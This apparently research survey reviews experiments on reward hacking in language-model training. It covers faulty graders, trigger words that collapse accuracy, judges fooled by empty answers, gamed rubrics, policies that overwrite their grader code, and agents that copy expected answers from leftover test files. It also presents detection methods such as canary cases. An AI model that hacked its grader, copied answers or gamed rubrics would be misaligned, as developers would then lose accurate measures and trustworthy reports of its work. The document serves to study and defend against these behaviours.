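Gupta and Joshi report similar results from maths experiments by Lv and colleagues, who inverted the rewards for whole questions. With 40% of questions inverted, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without inversions. It didn't learn at 50%, as the theory predicts when J is zero. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

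The errors may not be the only cause of that collapse. When Plesner and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with error-free rewards, its score peaked at 0.66, then fell to 0.51 by the end of the run. A model that deteriorates even with a correct grader can look unusually sensitive to grader errors. This is only a possible explanation, because the two experiments used different tasks and training methods.

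The harm from random errors also depends on the training settings. Gupta and Joshi report losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points in El Mansouri and colleagues' runs, which had a fixed length, a KL penalty and no clipping. Restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiment, two graders had the same J of 0.3, but the model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. It scored 20.8 with an error-free grader.

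A wrong answer stored by a builder agent, such as the total of 12480 in the invoice task, is the same on every attempt. Zhu and Kang ran the closest experiment, replacing correct reference answers to maths problems with a model's own wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the answers were replaced and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. About 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, so some rewards were correct even when all the answers were replaced.

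### Planting an error that the policy can trigger

Egashira and colleagues used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so a program could compute the true reward for every rollout. They trained two models for 500 steps with different planted errors, then tested them on 500 new sums. The table shows the percentage of correct attempts.

| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
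| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Fails right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

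The random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most a few points and OLMo's by up to 13.5. Training with the "python" error made both models lose an ability they already had. The share of sums that Qwen got right at least once in 16 attempts fell from 86% before training to 4% after it.

The policy learned to write something resembling Python code followed by an invented output, rather than adding the word to a correct calculation. In one example, the right answer was 79.637 and the policy gave −33.054. Once every rollout in a group contains the word, they all earn the same reward, so no update corrects the arithmetic. When the word was "Certainly", the policy mostly opened with it and then calculated correctly, so its accuracy stalled instead of collapsing.

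When Egashira and colleagues trained models with a grader that accepted answers within 10% of the right one, nearly every rollout was earning the reward by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving. They then made the grader accept wrong answers on only one side of the right one, either above or below. This grader made fewer errors at the start of training but produced worse policies, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that it taught the policy to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

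The "python" error did much less harm when the grader made it less consistently. When the grader passed the affected outputs 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's true reward fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. When the grader passed them half the time, the policy didn't exploit the error, and training was almost as good as with a correct grader.

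Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses the true reward, so it doesn't depend on how often the error occurs. The theory explains it better. Once the policy's average reward is above 0.5, training discourages a trick that works half the time.

Egashira and colleagues also repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the grader were correct. It did worse than the other models with some of the tolerance errors, and its accuracy collapsed at all but the smallest tolerance.

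False negatives caused much less damage, even when they were very common. One grader rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned to do the sums, though later than usual. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss these habits.

Using a correct grader once every 10 steps mostly prevented the stalled learning caused by tolerance and "Certainly", but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning.

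Three repeated runs showed the same patterns, as did a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that you can't predict the outcome from a grader's initial error rate. It is weaker evidence of how often a policy finds such an error in real tests, because Egashira and colleagues chose the triggers.

### Real faults in a public test suite

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied faults that were already in the MBPP tests. MBPP has an average of about three tests per problem. A later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 extra tests per problem, and these reject many programs that the original tests accept. Zhang trained one set of models with the original tests as the grader and another with the extra tests. The tasks, random seeds, settings and computing budget were the same for both.

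The main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, trained on 250 problems for 400 steps, with groups of eight rollouts and five seeds for each grader. Zhang repeated the experiment with small models from the DeepSeek and Llama families. The final test used 128 other MBPP problems and 164 HumanEval problems, always scored with the extra tests.

Before training, Zhang audited the tests by having the model write 16 programs for each problem. A problem's *leakiness* was the share of programs that failed the extra tests, among those that passed the original ones. The audit showed where the original tests were weak for that model.

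Zhang preregistered the main claims by fixing the questions and the criteria for success before collecting the data. Other claims are exploratory, because Zhang chose the analysis after seeing the results. These deserve less confidence, since a researcher who tries many analyses will probably find a striking result by chance.

The main preregistered question was whether training with the weaker tests lowers accuracy on new problems. The model trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had decided in advance that a loss was acceptable if its upper bound was below 1.5 points, and the upper bound was 0.75.

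This limit is large compared with the improvement from training. The models gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval, or about 2 points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain, and a loss of 1.5 points would be most of it. For Llama, the uncertainty range on the MBPP problems alone extends beyond the 1.5-point limit.

In an exploratory comparison, the model graded with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward on the training problems than the model graded with the extra tests. The two models were almost equally accurate on new problems, so most of the additional reward reflects easier grading rather than greater ability. A developer who saw only the training reward would have overestimated the model's progress.

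The audit was good at predicting where the original tests would reward programs that fail the extra tests. On problems the audit had flagged, 45.9% of Qwen's rewarded rollouts failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. The table shows the results for all three models.

| Result | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between leakiness and the share of rewarded rollouts that fail the extra tests | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 | Preregistered |
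| Difference in that share between flagged and other problems | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points | Preregistered |
| Share of those rollouts with truly wrong code | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% | Exploratory, apart from a preregistered minimum of 10% for DeepSeek |
| Accuracy lost on flagged new problems by training with the original tests | 1.6 points | −1.4 points | A loss, but very uncertain | Exploratory |

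The last row is only weak evidence that leaky tests harm accuracy on similar problems. Five problems account for 60% of the total loss for Qwen, and the difference has the opposite sign for DeepSeek.

A program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones may still be correct. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 such rollouts by Qwen, using written, human-approved rules for each problem. Of these, 1,342 (48%, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 61%) contained wrong code. In many of the others, the extra test was mistaken, used an input the problem didn't allow, or required a convention the problem didn't specify. The estimated share with wrong code started at 68.8% and fell as Zhang refined the rules. The higher figure for Llama comes from a less thorough review.

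The experiment therefore compares two imperfect graders. The extra tests reject some correct programs, which may have slowed learning in the model trained with them and made the original tests look less harmful than they were. But the final evaluation also used the extra tests, which should have favoured that same model. These effects work in opposite directions, and the experiment can't show which is larger.

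The audit could help a developer decide what to repair first, because 18 of the 250 problems account for about half of the rollouts that pass the original tests and fail the extra ones. In some of those 18 problems, though, the extra tests are at fault. The method also needs a second, stricter grader. Other researchers had already built one for MBPP, but a newly generated environment usually doesn't have one.

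### Why the rewarded mistakes did not spread

If the policy had learned to exploit the weak tests, false positives should have become more common during training. In the Qwen runs, about 15% of rewarded rollouts failed the extra tests at both the start and the end. In a preregistered follow-up, Zhang trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps and again found no increase in false positives. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong, but the Llama runs would have missed a rise of about four percentage points 63% of the time.

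Zhang tentatively suggests that training selected mistakes the model already made rather than teaching it new ones. The untrained models produced the same kinds of wrong output on most of the problems examined. On the problem that most consistently rewarded wrong code, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model hadn't settled on a single one that earned the reward.

A wrong program that passes the tests for one problem rarely helps with another, so the policy would have had to learn a separate trick for each problem. It also had few chances to do so. Zhang's counts imply about 6,400 rollouts in each 400-step run, or about 26 attempts at each problem, in roughly three groups of eight. The follow-up doubled this to about six groups.

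Egashira and colleagues trained on 128,000 rollouts, and using the word "python" earned a reward on every sum. Each reward made the model more likely to use the word on all later problems. This is the main difference between the two experiments, and it matches the theory's prediction about errors shared across tasks.

Over many groups, random flips favour no particular mistake. The weak MBPP tests always reward the same mistakes, but the policy can't easily learn to make them. It can learn to produce a word that always earns the reward, and that error then becomes more common as training continues.

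The MBPP tests didn't mislead a 1.5-billion-parameter model in 400 training steps. Three tests are easy to satisfy, though, so a stronger model might learn to write code for those cases alone.

### Graders that the policy can change

In the experiments described so far, the policy could influence its score only through its answer. An agent with access to files may also be able to change the grader itself. Gupta and Joshi describe two studies in which the policy could overwrite the code that scored it.

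In the study by Wu and Tang, early attempts to hack the grader failed and became less common. Later they returned and succeeded, most readily when the model rarely earned a reward by doing the task. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, eventually hacked the grader in 99.9% of rollouts and solved only 1.2% of the programming problems. A developer who saw the early attempts decline could easily have concluded that the hacking had stopped on its own.

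Khalifa and colleagues studied whether a model can learn to hack from its training examples. Many developers start with *distillation*, which trains a model on another model's recorded attempts, and then use reinforcement learning. Only 1.2% of the recorded attempts in the study contained hacking. Two of the six models trained on them, both from the Qwen family, began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, hacked little or not at all.

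Without distillation, two of eight models learned to hack, and their true reward stalled rather than collapsing. The share was similar with distillation, at two of six. The evidence for inheritance is how severe the hacking became, and that it disappeared when the researchers removed the examples with a low true reward.

Removing those examples requires a better grader than the one the policy can hack. Developers often keep only the recorded attempts that earn a reward, but successful hacks earn one too. In a set of 78,000 demonstrations, the number Yao and colleagues used, 1.2% would be about 940 examples. Reading all 78,000 to find them would take a long time, although searching for attempts that modify the grader's files could find the most obvious cases.

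### Small models and short problems

Most of these results come from a narrow range of models. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters. This is a particular problem in maths, where one study found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse with random rewards.

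Researchers disagree about why random rewards work almost as well as correct ones for Qwen. One possibility is that the test problems were in its training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could supply the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A benchmark on which random rewards work this well can't show much about how harmful grading errors are. Egashira and colleagues avoid this problem by generating new sums, and Zhang partly avoids it by including three model families.

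The tasks are also much shorter than the ones agents do. A policy writes one answer or one small program, and the grader checks it. In an environment with files and tools, the policy has more ways to influence the grader and may need several steps to do so. Gupta and Joshi found no training experiments on grading errors in such environments. Yao and colleagues came close by comparing filtered and unfiltered command-line tasks, but they changed task difficulty as well as grader quality.

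## Training experiments with judge and rubric rewards

In the experiments with planted errors, researchers knew in advance which outputs the grader would wrongly accept, but they do not know this about a judge. Open-ended work, such as a letter to a customer, also has no exact grader to measure the true reward. Some researchers therefore test judges on maths problems, where an answer checker can show the judge's mistakes. Others compare the judge used in training with stronger judges that the policy never trains against.

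### Policies that stopped answering

When one of their own training runs failed, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered that an LLM judge could accept answers that contained no solution, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When it was then tested on 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of its outputs were the same short phrase, which introduced some reasoning but gave none. Nearly all the rest were variants of that phrase. The judge marked about 90% of these outputs correct.

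Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's. When they hid the question, the share of content-free answers that this judge accepted fell from 87.6% to 0% on grade-school maths, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. A reference-free grader can't use this remedy, because it has only the question to judge the answer against. Having the judge reason step by step and vote five times made it worse on the grade-school problems, where it accepted 95.5% of the content-free answers.

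In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on 500 maths problems ten times with different random seeds. The judge was Qwen3-30B, again with reference answers. In five of the ten runs, the judge wrongly rewarded at least 200 of the 8,000 outputs, the paper's threshold for collapse. On grade-school problems, three of ten runs collapsed. Across both problem sets, 88% of the wrongly rewarded outputs were empty.

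The threshold is only 2.5% of outputs, so some of these collapses were much milder than the one Zhao and colleagues saw. The average run on the harder problems had 655 false positives, but Gupta and Joshi give the median as 168, so a few bad runs account for most of them. A 7-billion-parameter policy with the same judge had 96, 164 and 191 false positives in three runs, all below the threshold. It also solved more of the problems, which may be why it relied less on the trick. According to the theory, a trick gains less when the policy's average reward is already high.

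### Hardening the judge

The most direct remedy is to train the judge to reject the outputs it wrongly accepted. Li and colleagues searched for short strings that several judges wrongly accept, then fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on 10,000 examples. Half of the examples were correct answers, and the rest were the strings alone, the strings inside plausible solutions, and ordinary wrong answers.

With the hardened judge, none of the 20 runs collapsed. On the harder maths problems, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the policy's accuracy was 19.0% instead of 15.4%. Across both sets of problems, the number of rewarded empty outputs fell from 11,594 to 74. This is encouraging because the policies had found the empty output themselves, while the hardening was based on other strings. However, two of the ten policies on the harder problems still failed, ending up with very short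 answers.

Hardening a judge against some strings can also fail to protect it against others. Li and colleagues first trained another judge, Omni-Judge, only on strings they had discovered with Llama models. The hardened judge rejected all of those, but strings from other model families still fooled it on 32% of problems, about as many as before the training. When the training examples covered every type of string equally, the share fell to 10%, and it was 12% on a new round of strings.

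Zhao and colleagues used a simpler method to make a judge harder to fool. They added 20,000 opening sentences from model solutions to its training data and labelled them all as incorrect. The new judge accepted almost none of the content-free answers they tested, and its agreement with people remained high. But they didn't train a policy against it, and Li and colleagues later found strings that fooled the judge on 2% to 10% of problems.

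Li and colleagues also trained policies against the specialised judge General-Verifier. Their strings had fooled it on fewer than 4% of problems, yet all five runs collapsed. The policies wrote solutions that stopped before reaching an answer, and the judge made up the missing answer and approved it. Searching for strings that fool the judge would not reveal this fault, because it appears only when the judge reads an unfinished solution.

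### Preferences planted in a judge

Real judges have several biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added biases one at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B with a reward equal to a judge's usual score plus 0.5 if the output had a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed layout. They tested each feature on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions, for a total of eight runs.

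In six runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. Wang and colleagues define the start of exploitation as the point where the bonus had noticeably raised the average reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring outputs. The policy never exploited the bonus in the other two runs, one of which rewarded a blessing on instruction-following tasks and the other a fixed layout on medical questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy produced these features too rarely to discover the bonus.

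The policy exploited a bias sooner if the feature it favored was already relatively common in good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, by dividing the odds of the feature in good answers by its odds in the rest. On the instruction-following tasks, this ratio was 1.09 for the chosen words, which the policy exploited from step 116, and 0.53 for self-praise, which it exploited from step 478. They propose that training reinforces everything in a successful answer, including features that didn't help. The pattern holds almost perfectly, but there were only six runs.

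Models that learned to exploit the bonus scored lower than models trained without one. On an instruction-following benchmark, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a bonus, and 23.7 after learning to praise itself. On medical questions, the model that learned to use the chosen words improved from 42.8 to 44.4, but training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for exploitation in the training logs, using only the step number, input, output and score. Gupta and Joshi report that it flagged all six affected runs. A developer could use such an agent to decide when to stop a run, but would still have to repair the judge.

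### Predicting the first loophole

A developer would rather know which fault a policy will exploit before paying for the training run. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict this with a number they call *exposure*:

exposure = N × p × f

Here N is the number of rollouts per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's rollouts that use a particular trick, and f is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the trick. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewarded uses of the trick per step at the start of training. With 256 rollouts per step, a trick that the policy uses in 4% of rollouts and the judge accepts on 60% of problems has an exposure of about 6.1. If the policy uses the trick in only 0.3% of rollouts, exposure is about 0.7, even if the judge accepts it on 90% of problems.

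Lyu and colleagues studied 14 known tricks, such as answers that merely claim to be correct. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, used these tricks in only 19 of 174,760 responses. They therefore fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with tricks. They made three versions of the policy, and each trick made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third.

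They then trained these policies on maths problems against seven judges. They counted a trick as exploited when its share of wrongly accepted outputs rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. The table compares exposure with simpler predictors. The last column shows the probability that a randomly chosen exploited trick scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one, measured on 24 of the runs.

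| Predictor | Runs in which it named the first exploited trick | Probability of ranking an exploited trick higher |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| How often the judge accepts the trick | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| How often the policy uses the trick | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Low accuracy of the judge on ordinary answers | Can't distinguish tricks | 0.379 |

A judge's accuracy was worse than guessing, which would score 0.5, at predicting whether policies would exploit the judge. One judge was right on 97.9% of the policy's ordinary answers, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from was right on 93.3%, and policies exploited that model in one of three runs.

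Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions for ten further runs before training. In six, they planted just two tricks, choosing pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors predicted different tricks. Exposure predicted the right trick in all six. In the other four, they blocked one trick with a rule, as a developer might after finding a fault. Exposure correctly predicted the next trick in three of those four runs. Blocking the trick that the policy had exploited first in an earlier run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps.

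The theory explains the one wrong prediction, because training reinforces a trick only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average output. The judge accepted the predicted trick on 30% of problems, but it already accepted 26% of the policy's outputs, so the trick had almost no advantage. This may also explain why exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted trick received about 2.6 times the advantage it received on easy ones.

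In every main run with exploitation, the first trick to take hold had an exposure of at least 1.92. An exposure of 1.92 means that about 0.75% of the initial rollouts earned a reward by using the trick. Exposure doesn't predict later changes, because a trick that the judge accepts more often can replace the first one.

The results are good evidence that a developer should measure both the policy and the judge, but weaker evidence that the method would work in practice. Planted tricks made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, and the three control runs without them showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The method also requires a list of tricks to measure. For an agent with files and tools, that list would have to include actions such as writing a misleading final message or hiding an error, and nobody has a complete list.

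Developers can also find such faults without training. Under *best-of-n selection*, a developer samples n outputs and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. If 1% of outputs contain a trick that always gets the top score, and no honest output gets that score, the selected output will contain the trick about 15% of the time with 16 samples and 47% with 64. The judge's scores then overstate the quality of the selected outputs. A developer could therefore inspect the highest-scoring outputs from a large sample before training, without needing a list of known tricks.

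### Wrong verdicts on a rubric

Suppose a criterion requires a customer letter to state the invoice number, the amount and the new deadline. A judge that credits a letter without the deadline has given a wrong verdict. A better judge would fix that error, but it would not fix a flawed rubric, such as one with no criterion against threatening the customer with an invented late fee.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied these problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics but did not influence training.

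Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

| Training judge | Wrong share of new credits, medical | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

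An unreliable judge changes some of its verdicts by chance, and many of its new credits will be wrong, so the 39% at the start isn't evidence of hacking. The rise is more informative, though part of it could come from real improvements becoming rarer. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in wrong credits on medical questions, so a larger policy didn't solve the problem.

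The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weak judge made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, as with the missing deadline. In 35%, it treated something the answer implied as stated. In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. Splitting a compound criterion into separate ones might prevent some mistakes of the first kind.

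Three frontier models are too expensive to run on every criterion at every check, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when they hide the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking in mid-training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the weak judge's scores kept rising almost to the end. In these four runs, a developer could have used this measure to decide roughly when to stop.

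Other results also favour stronger judges, though the benefit varies. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In Plesner and colleagues' programming experiments, the best score was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. But in another study, replacing a rule-based maths checker with a far more accurate model added only 0.8 points. Of Lyu and colleagues' two related judges, the more accurate one was easier to exploit.

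### When the rubric is wrong

The other problem in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments occurred even with the strong judge. The trained policy covered more of the points in the rubric than the original model did, but its answers were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, but strong judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4% of prompts, a figure that Gupta and Joshi report.

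Mahmoud and colleagues think this happened because most of the criteria reward an answer for including something. The policy can satisfy more of them by writing longer answers with more claims, some of which will be wrong. The evidence for this is a correlation, and the judges without a rubric are language models with their own biases, but the disagreement is too large to ignore. A developer who checked progress with the same rubric would have missed it, even with an accurate judge.

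Rubrics work better when the model writing them has a reference answer. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, and those trained with rubrics written from reference answers scored 35.9. Without a reference, the model has to work out for itself what a good answer contains, so it may omit an important point or require a mistaken one, as a builder agent may when it writes its own answer key.

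Leaving out a criterion seems to do less harm than reversing one. Gupta and Joshi report that reversed rubrics lowered a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics caused a gradual decline. They compare this to the factor J from the theory, which would be negative for a reversed rubric but only smaller for an incomplete one. The comparison is loose, because a policy can also game a long rubric that is missing a criterion.

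### When the second judge is fooled too

For open-ended tasks, the usual evidence of hacking is that the training judge's scores rise faster than a stronger judge's. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a careful version of this test. Every 20 steps, the policy answers unfamiliar questions, and both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family grade the answers. A growing gap between their scores counts as hacking. A judge that always scores too high by the same amount wouldn't create or hide a growing gap.

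This works only if the bias adds the same amount to every answer. If both judges overrate long answers, their scores will rise together as the policy's answers get longer, and the gap may stay small. Gupta and Joshi report a study with a similar result. Policies exploited training judges of every size when those judges gave verdicts without reasoning first, and the stronger judge used for evaluation revealed this. When the training judges reasoned before deciding, the policies learned to fool the evaluation judge as well. These policies reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark that is also judged by a language model.

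Better training judges can therefore remove the warning sign without removing the problem. One way to look for the remaining error is to reword the answers without changing their content, then grade them again. In an experiment with a model that scores each reasoning step, 43% of a policy's gain in reward disappeared after rewording. If the content was the same, that part of the gain came from style. This check doesn't measure whether the content is right, so people would still need to read a sample of work like the customer letter.

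### Rewards from the policy's own majority answer

When the policy's own majority answer serves as the reference, there is no outside judge to fool. Gupta and Joshi report that in early work this method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the AIME 2024 maths competition from 12.9 to 40.2. But they warn that the competition's problems may have been in the model's training data, which makes the gain hard to interpret.

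Results were poor when training ran longer on larger collections. In one study, every reward based only on the policy's own outputs eventually caused collapse, by roughly step 1,000 even in the most stable settings. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. In another study, the share of correct rollouts fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward also rose.

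Because the reward measures agreement, a policy can increase its reward without becoming more accurate. In the earlier invoice example, where the vote selected the wrong total, each update would make that total more likely, and the policy might stop producing the right one. Once all the rollouts agreed, no further update would correct the mistake.

Average accuracy can hide this loss. Across three models in one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policies lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while the average success rate on a single attempt stayed level or rose. The policies became more consistent on problems they already solved often, but stopped solving others that they had solved only occasionally.

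Researchers have tried to slow the collapse without outside information. One method rewards the policy's confidence in its own answers. Policies exploited a fixed copy of the confidence scorer after about 100 steps. A scorer that changed along with the policy lasted the whole 150-step run but collapsed in longer runs elsewhere. These methods can't correct a wrong answer that the policy gives confidently and consistently.

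A small amount of outside checking works much better. In one experiment, software translated the majority answer into a formal statement and looked for a proof that a computer could verify. The model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 after training with the true answers. A valid proof doesn't guarantee a right answer, because the translation can be wrong. About 15% of the answers that passed this check were incorrect.

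In another experiment, researchers obtained correct answers for 20% of the problems. This prevented collapse when they chose the problems selectively, but not when they chose them at random. A correct answer changes nothing if the majority answer was already right, so choosing at random may have wasted many of them.

Even an unreliable check can help if it is used to weight answers rather than discard them. In a third experiment, a tool tried to verify each answer, and only 25% to 39% of the answers it approved were correct. Giving approved answers extra weight in the vote still improved on plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every answer the tool hadn't approved made the results worse, probably because many of those answers were correct.

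These checks work for maths, where answers can match exactly and a tool can test them. They also address a different failure from that of a model finding a trick that works on every task. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments with sums, a correct grader had to replace the faulty one every second step to prevent collapse, so a 20% supply of correct answers might not have been enough.

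## What developers report from their own training runs

Unlike researchers who plant an error in a grader and know what to look for, developers who run these systems for other reasons come across errors they hadn't planned. Some publish what they find. One such account is enough to show that a failure happens in practice, but not how often, because developers choose which incidents to publish. It also rarely establishes the cause, because they usually change several things between runs.

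### A loop that rewrites prompts

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running agents that improve other agents' prompts, mostly for contract review. An optimiser model rewrites a prompt, and the system reruns its tests and keeps the new prompt if the score doesn't drop. This isn't reinforcement learning, because no weights change, but it also selects for whatever raises the score.

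In one set of tests, a judge compared the agent's explanation of each contract violation with a human reviewer's. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with stock phrases full of terms the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding violations.

Wrong labels did more damage. Because of a bug, the software that turned reviewers' comments into labels marked some violations as acceptable, including a contract without the required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge counted this as a false alarm, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt. A builder agent that stores the wrong invoice total would likewise push a policy away from the correct reading.

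In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the rubric of a code-quality judge with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without any scores, and the software silently filled in 3 out of 5 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, because the 4s and 5s the judge had usually given were further from the reference scores than a constant 3. The system therefore kept the prompt with no rubric, and only a human audit caught the problem.

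Wahi also tuned the code-quality judge to match reference scores. The judge matched the reference score exactly on 80% of the 15 code directories in a tuning set, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Tuning on so few examples probably explains part of the drop. However, senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39. If the engineers' 15 were the tuning set, the judge matched 12 of those and 16 of the other 39 (41%), and some of the mismatches among the 39 may be due to errors by the model that labelled them.

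Four rounds of rewriting the rubric didn't help. Having the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, which Wahi considers the only reliable gain. But this is weak evidence for the change, because the judge's score matched on five more directories than in the previous round and three more than with the original prompt, and each result comes from a single run.

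Wahi lets fixed checks overrule the judge but never the reverse. In about 50 rounds of optimisation, a reviewing model approved six changes that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, and the system undid them after running the tests. Agent World Model instead lets a language model overrule the code, because faulty workspaces make its state checks reject good work. Wahi's scripts also failed on correct answers. One rejected quotations from a contract because they left out standard wording, and another crashed on an unexpected format. Whether the code or the model should overrule the other depends on which one makes errors that the optimiser can exploit.

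### A test that nobody should pass

One of the 47 cases in a contract test had a mistaken reference answer. To pass it, an agent had to report a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation, an answer that no honest reading of the contract would produce. Yet some agents passed all 47 cases, because they had copied the expected answers from files they found from earlier test runs. When Wahi removed the files and the tools for reading them, the score was 68.1%. On six test sets, agents with access to such files scored 100% every time, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% without access.

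A solvability check would normally have removed the faulty case, because any reward on an impossible task is a false positive. Such false positives are dangerous in training, but they also make impossible tasks useful for detecting cheating. Honest work explains almost none of the passes on an impossible task, so a pass is strong evidence of cheating even if nobody knows how the trick works. A pass on an ordinary task has to be investigated, because it could come from either honest work or a trick.

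Suppose that an agent cheats in 1% of rollouts and always passes when it does. If honest rollouts pass an ordinary task half the time, about 2% of the passes on that task involve cheating. But if honest rollouts pass an impossible task by luck one time in 10,000, about 99% of the passes on that task involve cheating.

Wahi now plants such tasks on purpose and calls them canary cases. For the invoice task, a developer could store a total that no reading of the payment policy produces. A model that copied the total from a leftover answer file or tampered with the script would pass. The builder's mistaken 12480 would work poorly as a canary case, because a model that misread the payment policy in the same way would pass without cheating. A canary case also wouldn't reveal the script's failure to check the rows, because a model that added up the right invoices but listed only three of them would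 report the correct total and fail.

Passing a planted task shouldn't earn a reward in training. A lone pass in a group of eight would get an advantage of +2.65, which would teach the policy to cheat. Penalising the pass might instead teach the policy to recognise planted tasks and cheat only on the others. Recording the pass without letting it change the weights avoids both problems. Wahi acknowledges that an agent could fail a planted task deliberately, though he hasn't seen one do so.

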